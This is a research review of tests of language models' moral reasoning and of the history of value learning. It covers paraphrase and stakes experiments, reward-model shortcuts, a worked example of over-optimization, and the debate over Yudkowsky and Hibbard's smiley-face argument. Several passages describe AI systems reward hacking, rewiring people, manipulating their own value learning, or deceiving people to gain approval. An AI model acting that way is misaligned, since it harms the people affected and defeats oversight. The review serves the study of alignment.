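A model might give a sound answer by working through the moral considerations or by reproducing patterns from its training text. Haas and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the distinction between performance and competence. People's good moral judgements are usually taken as a sign of an underlying ability, but that inference needs separate support when the judgements come from a language model.

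The *Nature* paper proposes ways to test this, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news outlet. Researchers should begin with questions that models cannot have seen, designed so that the familiar answer is wrong. One example uses artificial insemination to create very unusual family relationships. Researchers should also repeat each question in different words and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Finally, they should change one detail at a time. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference.

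These tests work because the two explanations predict different results.

| Change to the case | If the model applies the norm | If the model follows the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Different words, same facts | The verdict stays the same | The verdict may change |
| Similar words, but a decisive fact is different | The verdict changes | The verdict may stay the same |
| A situation unlike those in the training text | The verdict still follows the norm | The verdict follows the most similar familiar case |

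Researchers need to test both whether a model's answers stay the same when a case is reworded and whether they change when an important fact changes. A model that answered "it's wrong" to everything would pass the first test perfectly, and one that changed its answer at the slightest difference would appear to pass the second.

Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, does not think current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

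### Same decision, different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, varied the wording and the stakes together. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three simulated jobs that each ended in a decision:

- whether to stop a chemical leak without the required approval
- whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer
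- whether to tell a bank's prospective customer how it uses personal data, or only link to the privacy policy

Each job came in five paraphrases and at five levels of stakes, raised by changes such as a higher price or a more harmful leak. The researchers ran every combination 100 times per model. They considered both options in these versions morally defensible, so they tested the verdicts for consistency rather than correctness.

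With the stakes held constant, rewording changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points at least once.

Yet when the researchers averaged over the paraphrases, most models responded to the stakes in an orderly way. They measured this by dividing the net change in a model's recommendation rate between the lowest and highest stakes by the total movement, up and down, along the way, then correcting for chance. Suppose a model recommends the expensive plan in 90, 70, 40, 20 and 10 percent of runs as the price rises. The net change and the total movement are both 80 points, so the score before the correction is 1. If the rates were 90, 50, 70, 20 and 40 percent, the net change would be 50 points and the total movement 130, giving a score of about 0.38.

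Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9, but a model whose answers don't depend on the stakes at all also scores 1. Some models clearly did respond to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the more expensive plan 96 percent of the time when the extra cost was trivial, and 2 percent of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension.

In further versions of each job, extra information settled the conflict, so everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same option. GPT-5.4 handled these almost perfectly in the banking job, even though its decisions had been unstable when the right choice was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only about 72 percent of the time. In some runs, it still gave details from the bank's internal documents after the legal team had reported errors in them and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

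Libert and colleagues conclude that none of the nine models had a coherent policy across the three jobs. This describes the decisions fairly, and anyone deploying such a system should worry about it. But the inconsistency is weaker evidence that the models had learned no norms, because when a norm permits both options, something else has to determine the choice, and here it was often the phrasing.

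### Do the choices fit a ranking?

A model that weighs moral considerations should also make consistent choices. If it judges harm worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disloyalty, it should judge harm worse than disloyalty. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this property, called transitivity, in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Like Libert and colleagues, they tested whether verdicts were consistent with each other, not whether the verdicts were right.

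The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received pairs of one-sentence descriptions and had to choose the morally worse one. The descriptions showed violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers compared every principle with every other, which made 21 pairs. They used six sets of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. For each choice, they recorded the probability that the model's first output would be "1" or "2".

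| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the likelier answer in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with at least 90 percent probability | 8 |
| The probabilities fit a mixture of several rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that passed the strictest single-ranking test. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, physical harm was at the top of Grok's ranking with the options in one order and second from the bottom with the order reversed.

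Wasson and colleagues emphasise how weak and unstable the rankings were, but 36 of the 60 sets passed, far more than chance would produce. If a coin flip decided which answer was likelier in each pair, the 21 results could form 2^21 patterns, of which only 7! = 5,040 correspond to a ranking, so a set would pass about once in 416 attempts. The models' choices were therefore highly structured, although some of that structure may have come from the order of the options. If the researchers always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always chose the first option would appear to rank them perfectly, and swapping the options in each pair would reverse the ranking.

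Averaging over both orders should largely cancel a preference for the first option. When the researchers averaged all of each model's choices, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, with only small differences in between. They call this an artefact because the averaged rankings did not match those in any individual set. They are right that presenting the average as the ranking a model uses in each decision would be misleading. But a preference for the first option could not by itself explain why four models from different companies agreed.

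Severity may be part of the explanation, since people had rated the physical-harm descriptions as worse than the disloyalty ones in every set. The models may have been responding to how bad the acts were, which is still morally important, without ranking the principles themselves. Wasson and colleagues also had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, so their results don't show whether models that reason first would be more consistent.

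### Testing the reasons

*MoReBench* (2025) examines the reasons models give by scoring their analyses of moral dilemmas against criteria written by philosophers, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected. When the criteria were weighted by importance, strong models satisfied only about 60 to 75 percent of them.

Zhu and Lazar argue that these scores underestimate the models, because a good answer need not mention every relevant consideration. They had models write the criteria for a case, as the philosophers had, and measured how much of the philosophers' content the models' lists captured. They tested seven models on a sample of 100 dilemmas, and the table gives results for five of them.

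| Model | Score for its own analysis | Philosophers' content captured by its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow by MoReBench's own standards. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes, which affected 44 percent of all criteria. The average score of 13 models on all 500 public dilemmas then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

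This study is the most optimistic of those from 2026. It shows that models can list most of the considerations that philosophers think matter, so low scores on MoReBench are poor evidence that models miss those considerations. As Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, it tests only the considerations that models state, so it doesn't show whether those considerations determine the models' verdicts.

The small models' results also give reason to doubt the measure. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Llama's analyses were much worse. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. But a generic list covering consequences, autonomy and uncertainty might match many criteria for almost any dilemma. Comparing each philosopher's criteria with a model's list for a different dilemma would show how much of the match is generic.

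Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Other language models classified the reasoning using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from punishment and self-interest, through social expectations and rules, to abstract principles.

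The judges placed 86 percent of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent for people. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas. Most models' stated reasons broadly matched their chosen actions, but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

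Their results don't support such a strong conclusion. A moral philosopher would probably also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas, and could still reach a different verdict in each. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and in principle people can defend either of Heinz's options at any stage, so it is unclear how a choice alone can belong to a low stage. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that developers train models towards the kind of language that defines the highest stages, which also weakens the results. The figures are somewhat inconsistent too, since the shares of responses at each stage imply an average of 5.12, while the averages for the 13 models imply 5.38. The mismatches between reasons and choices would be the most worrying finding if they held up under a better way of scoring choices.

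Questioning a model's argument is a harder test of its reasons. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas. A judge model identified the type of argument in each response and generated follow-up questions that usually expose weak points in that type of argument. For an argument from consequences, one such question is whether the consequences are likely. A model that had only copied the form of an argument should struggle to defend the individual steps.

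The models mostly defended their verdicts well. However, for each model whose reasoning the judge could examine, the final answer used a different type of argument from the reasoning before it in at least 20 percent of dilemmas. This makes the final explanation a less reliable guide to how the model reached its decision, although both arguments may be sincere and correct, since several good arguments can support the same verdict. The two judge models were also among the nine tested, but the researchers reviewed cases in which the judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed.

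Applying a norm supplied in advance is a separate ability. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that most tests measure whether models share people's values and neglect whether they can apply a moral principle to a case. RIET Lab, which produced the paper, tested how well twelve frontier models could apply principles. The models scored low at first, but follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the framing of the task caused much of the shortfall. A model that can apply a norm may therefore still fail a test because of how the question is presented.

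### What wording cannot explain

Some people think the question is close to settled. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and recommends that readers try the best models on their own dilemmas. A model that only imitates moral reasoning might also hold a good conversation about a dilemma, but some experimental results are hard to explain by wording alone.

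The best evidence comes from the banking job in Libert and colleagues' experiment. After extra information settled the conflict, the correct choice was to disclose the details in half of the runs and withhold them in the other half. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in almost all of them, across five paraphrases and five levels of sensitivity. Always disclosing or always withholding would have been right only half the time. To succeed by wording alone, the model would have needed cues to the correct choice that survived every paraphrase. The simpler explanation is that it responded to what the customer wanted and what the bank allowed.

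Claude Sonnet 4.6's response to the elderly customer supports the same conclusion. Averaged over five wordings, its recommendation rate fell from 96 to 2 percent as the price rose, which one would expect if the customer's interests counted against the sale.

If a model has learned a pattern that holds however the case is phrased, and that changes the verdict when the customer's interests change, it has already learned much of what people mean by a norm. A defender of the wording account could still call this a richer pattern, such as "an expensive product and a vulnerable customer make a bad sale", but the two sides would then disagree only about how far such patterns extend. A model might have learned thousands of narrow ones, each reliable in familiar situations, without the more general norm that would connect them. Unfamiliar cases, like those Haas and colleagues propose, are the best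 way to find out. Kilov and colleagues' cluttered stories tested for a related weakness, since a model can't apply a norm to facts it hasn't picked out.

Wording clearly affects verdicts, and Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may have an underlying policy that the phrasing distorts, or it may have no policy beyond its responses to different phrasings. The orderly response to stakes favours the first explanation, at least in some situations, because without an underlying policy there would be little reason for the average over several paraphrases to make moral sense. If that is right, developers could train models to give the same verdict however a case is worded. Until they succeed, an operator could put each important case to the model in several wordings and refer it to a person whenever the verdicts differ.

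## What happens when a system acts on the values it has learned?

A program that only gives verdicts judges the cases people bring to it. If its learned norm is wrong about one patient in a hundred, it makes a mistake in roughly that proportion of cases. A system that acts on learned values chooses which situations to bring about, so a rare mistake in the norm can become a common one. Writers on value learning were already arguing about this danger in 2006, over a proposal to teach machines to recognize happiness.

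### Learning happiness from faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed that machines should learn what to care about. He thought that laws of robot behaviour, like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, would always be ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Under his proposal, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into much more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy. Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person as a mother values each of her children.

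In a draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He added in a June 2006 email that Yudkowsky was criticising an old version of the idea. By 2004, Hibbard wanted the machine to keep updating its understanding of human happiness, and the people it currently recognised to confirm or correct that understanding.

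Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), replied that telling two things apart is different from putting them in different categories. Suppose the training data contain three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. The AI later encounters a new human smile and a molecular smiley face. One category that fits the labels includes only the human smile, and another includes both. The AI may detect every difference between the two objects and still count both as smiles. Its learning method determines which category it uses, and that category is right only if it matches people's preferences.

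Yudkowsky argues that adding smiley faces to Hibbard's training data as negative examples would not be enough, because people have not imagined most of the borderline cases a powerful AI could create, and new cases can raise new moral considerations. He mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal battle. An AI could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case had no influence on the labels.

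As in the hospital example, the labels fit more than one category. Yudkowsky showed that they don't rule out the bad category, but he didn't show that a real system would learn it. A learner with a suitable bias might well learn the human category instead.

His other scenario is harder to answer, because the classifier in it makes no mistakes. Suppose the AI learns exactly which expressions people would call smiles. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can alter people's faces so that they smile permanently. Smiles were good evidence of happiness in training because happiness usually caused them, but that correlation no longer holds once the AI produces smiles in another way.

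In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument, but acknowledged that his AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), still holds that machines should learn human values statistically, because people can't state them adequately as rules. To keep the system from modifying people in this way, the book has it evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. If people today would be horrified by a future in which machines had rewired everyone to be content, the contentment of the rewired people would not count in its favour. But people also change their values for good reasons, and a system that always consulted their earlier selves would resist those changes too.

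### Why searching for high scores finds the mistakes

The following example, written for this report, shows how a score can be useful for ordinary choices but harmful when a system searches hard for the highest-scoring option.

Suppose a system scores written answers, each with a quality *q* and a length *l*. These are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The people who labelled the training data slightly favoured longer answers, so the learned score is *r* = *q* + 0.5*l*. But answers get worse the further they are from the average length in either direction, and their true value is *q* − *l*².

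The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. From the standard formulas for normal variables, an answer with score *r* has an expected quality of *r*/1.25 = 0.8*r* and an expected length of 0.5*r*/1.25 = 0.4*r*. The variance of length among answers with that score is 0.8. The expected value of *l*² is this variance plus the square of the expected length, or 0.8 + 0.16*r*². Subtracting it from the expected quality gives

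expected true value = 0.8*r* − 0.8 − 0.16*r*²

The table shows what happens when the system generates a number of answers and picks the one with the highest score.

| Answers generated | Typical top score | Expected quality | Expected loss from length | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random pick) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
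| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.5 | −1.2 |

Picking the best of 50 answers by score is clearly better than picking one at random. The expected true value peaks at a score of 2.5 and then falls, because quality grows in proportion to the score while the loss from length grows with its square. The best of a million answers scores more than twice as high as the best of 50, but it is worse than a random answer.

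An ordinary held-out test would not reveal this, because fewer than one random answer in a million scores above 5.4 and the test would almost certainly contain none. Such rare answers could be ignored if the program only classified answers, but a system that searches for high scores will find them.

The damage depends on what the score gets wrong. If length did no harm, so that the true value were simply *q*, the expected true value would be 0.8*r*, and more searching would always help, though less than with a perfect score. More searching lowers the true value when the harm from something the score ignores or rewards grows faster than the benefit from the good features.

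A system that has learned the wrong values might not look broken. As *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out, a system can make coherent decisions with respect to any utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome), so one with a faulty function could competently pursue a bizarre goal.

### Staying uncertain about values

If the danger comes from searching hard for actions that rate highly on a single learned score, one remedy is to keep several candidate scores. Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* proposed this. According to LessWrong's article on value learning, Dewey objected that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a system maximise its rewards, which can diverge from what people value. He suggested giving the system a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for assigning each a probability, based on everything the system has observed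 and done. The system then evaluates an action by multiplying the action's value under each function by that function's probability and adding up the results.

Uncertainty about which value function is correct gives a system some reason for caution, but an unlikely function can still determine its choice if the values that function assigns are large enough. Suppose the system assigns 99.9 percent probability to a function that values happy people and 0.1 percent to one that counts smiling faces. Helping people is worth 10 under either function. Making tiny smiley faces is worth −100 under the first and 1,000,000 under the second. The expected value of making them is 0.999 × (−100) + 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about 900, compared with 10 for helping people, so the system makes the faces. The designer could prevent this by rescaling each function so that its better action is worth 1 and its worse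 action 0. But evidence about which function is correct does not determine how to compare their scales, so the designer has to choose.

The rule for updating the probabilities also needs assumptions about how evidence relates to values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a system cannot get these assumptions from behaviour alone. If the rule treats every smile as evidence that people like what is happening, a system that produces smiles artificially will assign a higher probability to the wrong function.

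A system that learns while it acts may be able to influence what it learns. *Value learners and wireheading* describes a sandwich-delivery drone that has to judge an action by the utility function it will have after taking it. The essay argues that Dewey's design prevents wireheading in the traditional sense, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal, because the updates follow an abstract rule rather than a physical signal. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers a different kind of interference, in which a system may try to manipulate the learning process because its present values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones. Armstrong finds that this problem can be fully solved for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, but adds that nobody yet knows how to build general agents of this kind.

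Soares was more concerned with what the training data leave open, and asked in *The Value Learning Problem* how a system could identify the respects in which its labelled examples give it little information. Taylor and colleagues (2016) made this a research topic called "inductive ambiguity identification", in which a system notifies people when its training data leave the classification of a new case highly underdetermined. They wanted very strong guarantees, such as that the system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

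Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, gives the example of a tank classifier that learned to sort photographs by brightness. A better system would detect that "tank" and "dim picture" both fit its labels. It could then make new pictures that fit only one of the two categories and ask a person which category was intended.

The hospital program could use the same idea. Its four surviving rules split two against two over the patient who would benefit greatly but refuses treatment, so it would refer the case to a doctor. This works well with four rules, but it is hard to decide how many candidate rules to include. If the program considers every possible rule, the surviving rules split evenly on every unseen case, and it refers them all. If it considers only rules based on benefit, they may all favor treating the patient, and it doesn't refer the case. A useful warning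 system therefore needs a hypothesis space that includes the right rule and the plausible mistakes but excludes patternless lists of verdicts.

### What should "values" mean?

Dewey's method represents values as utility functions, which economists usually derive from people's preferences. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that preferences, understood as a record of what a person chooses, contain too little information for this purpose. In one experiment, children could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and received the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats even though they understood the rule. A learner that looked only at their choices would infer that they wanted fewer treats. Sotala also cites research showing that wanting and liking involve distinct processes in the brain, so people can crave something without enjoying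 it.

A list of preferences also gives no guidance when circumstances change. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above a property with no upper limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners lost little, and air travel became practical. A system that had learned only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have inferred that the law should change, because it would have no information about why they preferred it.

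Sotala's alternative starts from how the brain learns. People come to associate certain kinds of situation with rewards such as food, company or relief from pain. They attach positive or negative feelings to their concepts of these situations and begin to value the situations for their own sake. Sotala defines a person's values as these emotionally charged concepts. A value learner would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict how the person would judge an unfamiliar outcome.

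A system could satisfy these values by rewriting the person's mind, so Sotala would also have it judge its own actions by the person's values and forbid any rewriting the person would not approve of. The paper also suggests that when a person's values conflict, the system might nudge the person towards a resolution that is easier to satisfy, provided their existing values endorse the nudging. This is uncomfortably close to the error Hibbard admitted, and differs from it only if the system judges consent accurately. Sotala acknowledges that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

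### Shortcuts in reward models

In the systems that developers build, learning the values is separate from acting on them, much as Hibbard proposed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the task into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training a system by reinforcement learning to maximise it. For language models, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and another model then learns to write answers that score highly.

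The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferred answer has score *a* and the rejected one has score *b*, the predicted probability of that preference is

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Any feature of an answer that helps predict those choices can therefore raise its score, even if it doesn't make the answer better.

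In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of reward model on pairs of solutions to maths problems, then trained a language model against each. Maths is convenient because researchers can check the final answers. The table's first column of figures shows the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranked correctly, and the second shows the share of problems the language model solved after training.

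| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting language model) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM (the paper's own method) | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the standard reward model, but the language model trained against it became much worse at maths than when it started. The language model's predicted reward and true accuracy diverged during training, as in the worked example. The held-out test was of little use in predicting this, since a difference of less than two points in ranking accuracy accompanied a difference of nearly twenty in problems solved.

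Yang and colleagues also tested whether length affected scores, by grouping the preferred solutions by length and averaging the scores in each group. CausalRM's averages were nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models' scores varied substantially and tended to fall as solutions grew longer. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that reward models favour long answers, so a developer who corrected for a bias towards length would have made these models worse. Because the test compared different solutions rather than longer and shorter versions of the same one, some of the difference in scores may have reflected quality.

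In the flattery test, the researchers used data from ordinary conversations and added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred training answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30 percent of both, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. The standard reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6 to 59.2 percent, while CausalRM's fell from 72.3 to 70.6 percent.

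A model could learn to rely on the phrase partly because it predicted the preferred answer well. If the researchers added it to each answer independently, exactly one answer had it in 68 percent of the training pairs, and that answer was the preferred one in 94 percent of those pairs. Choosing the answer with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would then be right 80 percent of the time. The standard model was right less often on the original data, where it had to judge the answers themselves. But "Sure, here is the response:" is not much like flattery, and a fixed phrase is probably easier for a model to ignore than subtle agreement with a user's opinions.

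*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) tested a pattern closer to flattery. In the data, a user tentatively suggests an answer to a question. During training, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied a correct answer. The researchers then weakened or reversed this pattern in a series of test sets and recorded each reward model's lowest accuracy. They did the same with shoe reviews, in which positive training examples mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size.

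| Reward model | Lowest accuracy, agreeing phrase | Lowest accuracy, shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| CRM (an earlier correction) | 54% | 34% |
| CARD (the paper's own method) | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

On the shoe reviews, the standard model did much worse than random scoring because it followed colour and size even when they led to the wrong answer. CARD removed much of the error, but its accuracy of 60 or 63 percent is still low. Both studies used small models and shortcuts that the researchers had added deliberately, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to commercial systems.

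### How can a method tell a shortcut from a reason?

CARD and CausalRM both split a model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the score from only one of them. They differ in how they decide what belongs in each part.

In Ng and colleagues' experiments, CARD received a label for the shortcut, such as whether the agreeing phrase was present, and learned to make the scoring part independent of it. This is a sensible repair, but like the dedicated test sets for the welfare benefit, it requires somebody to know about the problem already.

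CausalRM doesn't need anyone to name the shortcut. It limits how much information can be held in the part of the representation used for scoring. It also trains a second predictor to guess people's preferences from the unused part, while adjusting the representation to make that predictor fail. The results are good, but it isn't obvious why the method should discard a shortcut. A phrase that predicts preferences would help the second predictor, so training should push the phrase out of the unused part, just as it pushes out real quality. The training objective doesn't distinguish the reasons for a preference from features that predict it by accident.

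Ng and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the right features can be recovered without a label for the shortcut if labellers differ enough. Every labeller must respond to all the features that matter, and no irrelevant feature may influence every labeller. The method can then keep what the labellers have in common. For example, if one labeller likes long answers and another likes lists, the method discards both preferences.

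They acknowledge that the method could not distinguish an irrelevant feature that influences everybody from one that matters. If all the labellers enjoy flattery, the method will treat flattery as a value. It could also make the opposite mistake and discard a feature that matters. The three labellers whose majority votes formed a cycle each considered a different fact about the patients, so a method that kept only what they share would discard all three facts.

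### Do language models refute the early worry?

By 2023, people could ask a language model whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should change the minds of Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, three writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett separates three things that people often run together:

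- An AI may understand what people value, but lie about it or stay silent.
- People may have a function they can consult, which distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as a person does.
- An AI may be motivated to act on that function.

Barnett claims that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was well on the way to providing the function. He says MIRI's writers had described the function itself as hard to obtain. In a 2017 talk, for instance, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse's instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out other things he cares about. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be incapable of understanding them.

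Barnett summarises MIRI as replying that its worry was always that an AI would not care about human values, not that it would fail to understand them. On this view, any sufficiently intelligent system will come to understand human values, and nearly all of the problem is getting it to pursue a chosen goal. Soares has written that the "lion's share" of the problem is directing a powerful mind at any goal at all, rather than choosing the goal.

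The early texts support Barnett on the history. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communication, because no training data could fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good". The summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced *The Value Learning Problem*, warns that a machine will act as programmed even if the program fits human intentions poorly. Both worries are about specifying the goal, but the contraception example in *The Value Learning Problem* expresses a worry about motivation. MIRI's writers had both concerns, and language models are relevant mainly to the first. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such good language ability so early. A later commenter on Barnett's post says the whole field made the change between about 2007 and 2023.

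The more important question now is whether judgement as good as a person's is good enough to act on. Some people who replied to Barnett argue that it is not, because a system that searches harder needs a more accurate objective. In the worked example, the same score was helpful for choosing among 50 answers but harmful for choosing among a million. Another reply is that human labels may teach a system what looks good to people rather than what is good. A system that searched for outcomes people would approve of might then become very good at deceiving them.

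Barnett's side has a good case against the original example, because a current language model would almost certainly call a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces a terrible outcome, as Hibbard predicted a capable system would. But good answers about such a famous example are weak evidence of how a model would judge outcomes nobody has described, and most tests of models' moral judgement use cases that people have already prepared.

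The reward-model experiments offer more direct evidence, and they support the critics. Yang and colleagues built their reward models from versions of the Qwen2.5 language model with about seven billion parameters. Such a model could probably explain that an opening phrase does not make an answer better, yet the standard score trained from it still relied on the phrase. So even if a language model can describe what people value, a score trained from it may not reflect those values. A much larger model might do better, especially if developers asked for its judgement directly instead of training a score on doctored data.

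Barnett also questions how much accuracy safety requires. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that present methods could not be expected even to keep an AI from killing everyone, let alone to give it perfect goals. Rejecting catastrophic plans takes less moral precision than finding the best possible outcome, so a language model might be reliable enough to veto plans before it is reliable enough to choose them. However, a system that kept searching for a plan that passed could find a catastrophic one that the model failed to reject.

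## Does teaching the reasons behind the labels help?

Teachers usually explain their verdicts. A doctor who tells a student to accept a patient's refusal will usually add that the decision belongs to the patient, which rules out the benefit rule without the student having to see another case. Developers of language models have also begun to write down the values they want a model to have, with reasons, and to train the model on text about those values as well as on examples of good behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for instance, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have, and plays a large part in their training.

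*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to teach a model the reasons behind the labels. After pretraining, the model learns to predict a large collection of synthetic documents that discuss a model spec, a document that sets out how the model should behave. It then goes through the usual training on examples. These are labelled cases, since each shows a situation and the right response to it.

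### Same cheeses, different values

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues took two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B. They trained one on documents that attributed its taste in cheese to a preference for affordable, accessible things, and the other on documents that attributed the same taste to an attachment to American culture. The documents released with *Model Spec Midtraining* include a survey of the model's opinions on regional American food and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack, written as if by the model. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

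When the researchers asked about other subjects, the first copy consistently preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Both copies had the same cheese labels, so the labels can't explain this difference. A norm of affordability fits every label, and so does a norm of loyalty to America, or a bare list of favourite cheeses. Counting the norms that fit a set of labels shows in theory that the labels don't determine the norm, and these two models showed it in practice when they judged new cases by different values. It is as if two hospitals had trained programs on the same patients and one program had learned the benefit rule and the other the consent rule.

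As a control, Li and colleagues trained copies on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese examples. These copies showed the intended values less strongly than copies also trained on the cheese examples. The examples therefore seemed to strengthen whichever value the documents had attached to them.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six models and measured this strengthening directly. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 50 percent with the documents alone and 45 percent with the cheese examples alone. If the two effects added up, the combination would give 55 percent. A result of 70 percent would mean that combining the documents and examples had added 15 points beyond the sum of their separate effects.

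Baines and colleagues made twelve such comparisons, testing two values in each of six models. They found a clear extra effect in six comparisons, a marginal effect in one and no significant effect in five. The Llama model showed the largest extra effect for America but none for affordability, while a Mistral model showed the reverse. In three models, the America documents produced more pro-American answers without the cheese examples than with them. The researchers lacked some of the original data and scoring code, and ran each combination only once.

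The experiment is still good evidence of underdetermination, which requires only that models trained on the same labels end up with different values. It is weaker evidence that stated reasons control what a model learns from its labels, because in several of the repeated runs the documents seem to have changed the model's values directly, and the cheese examples contributed little.

### From cheese to office agents

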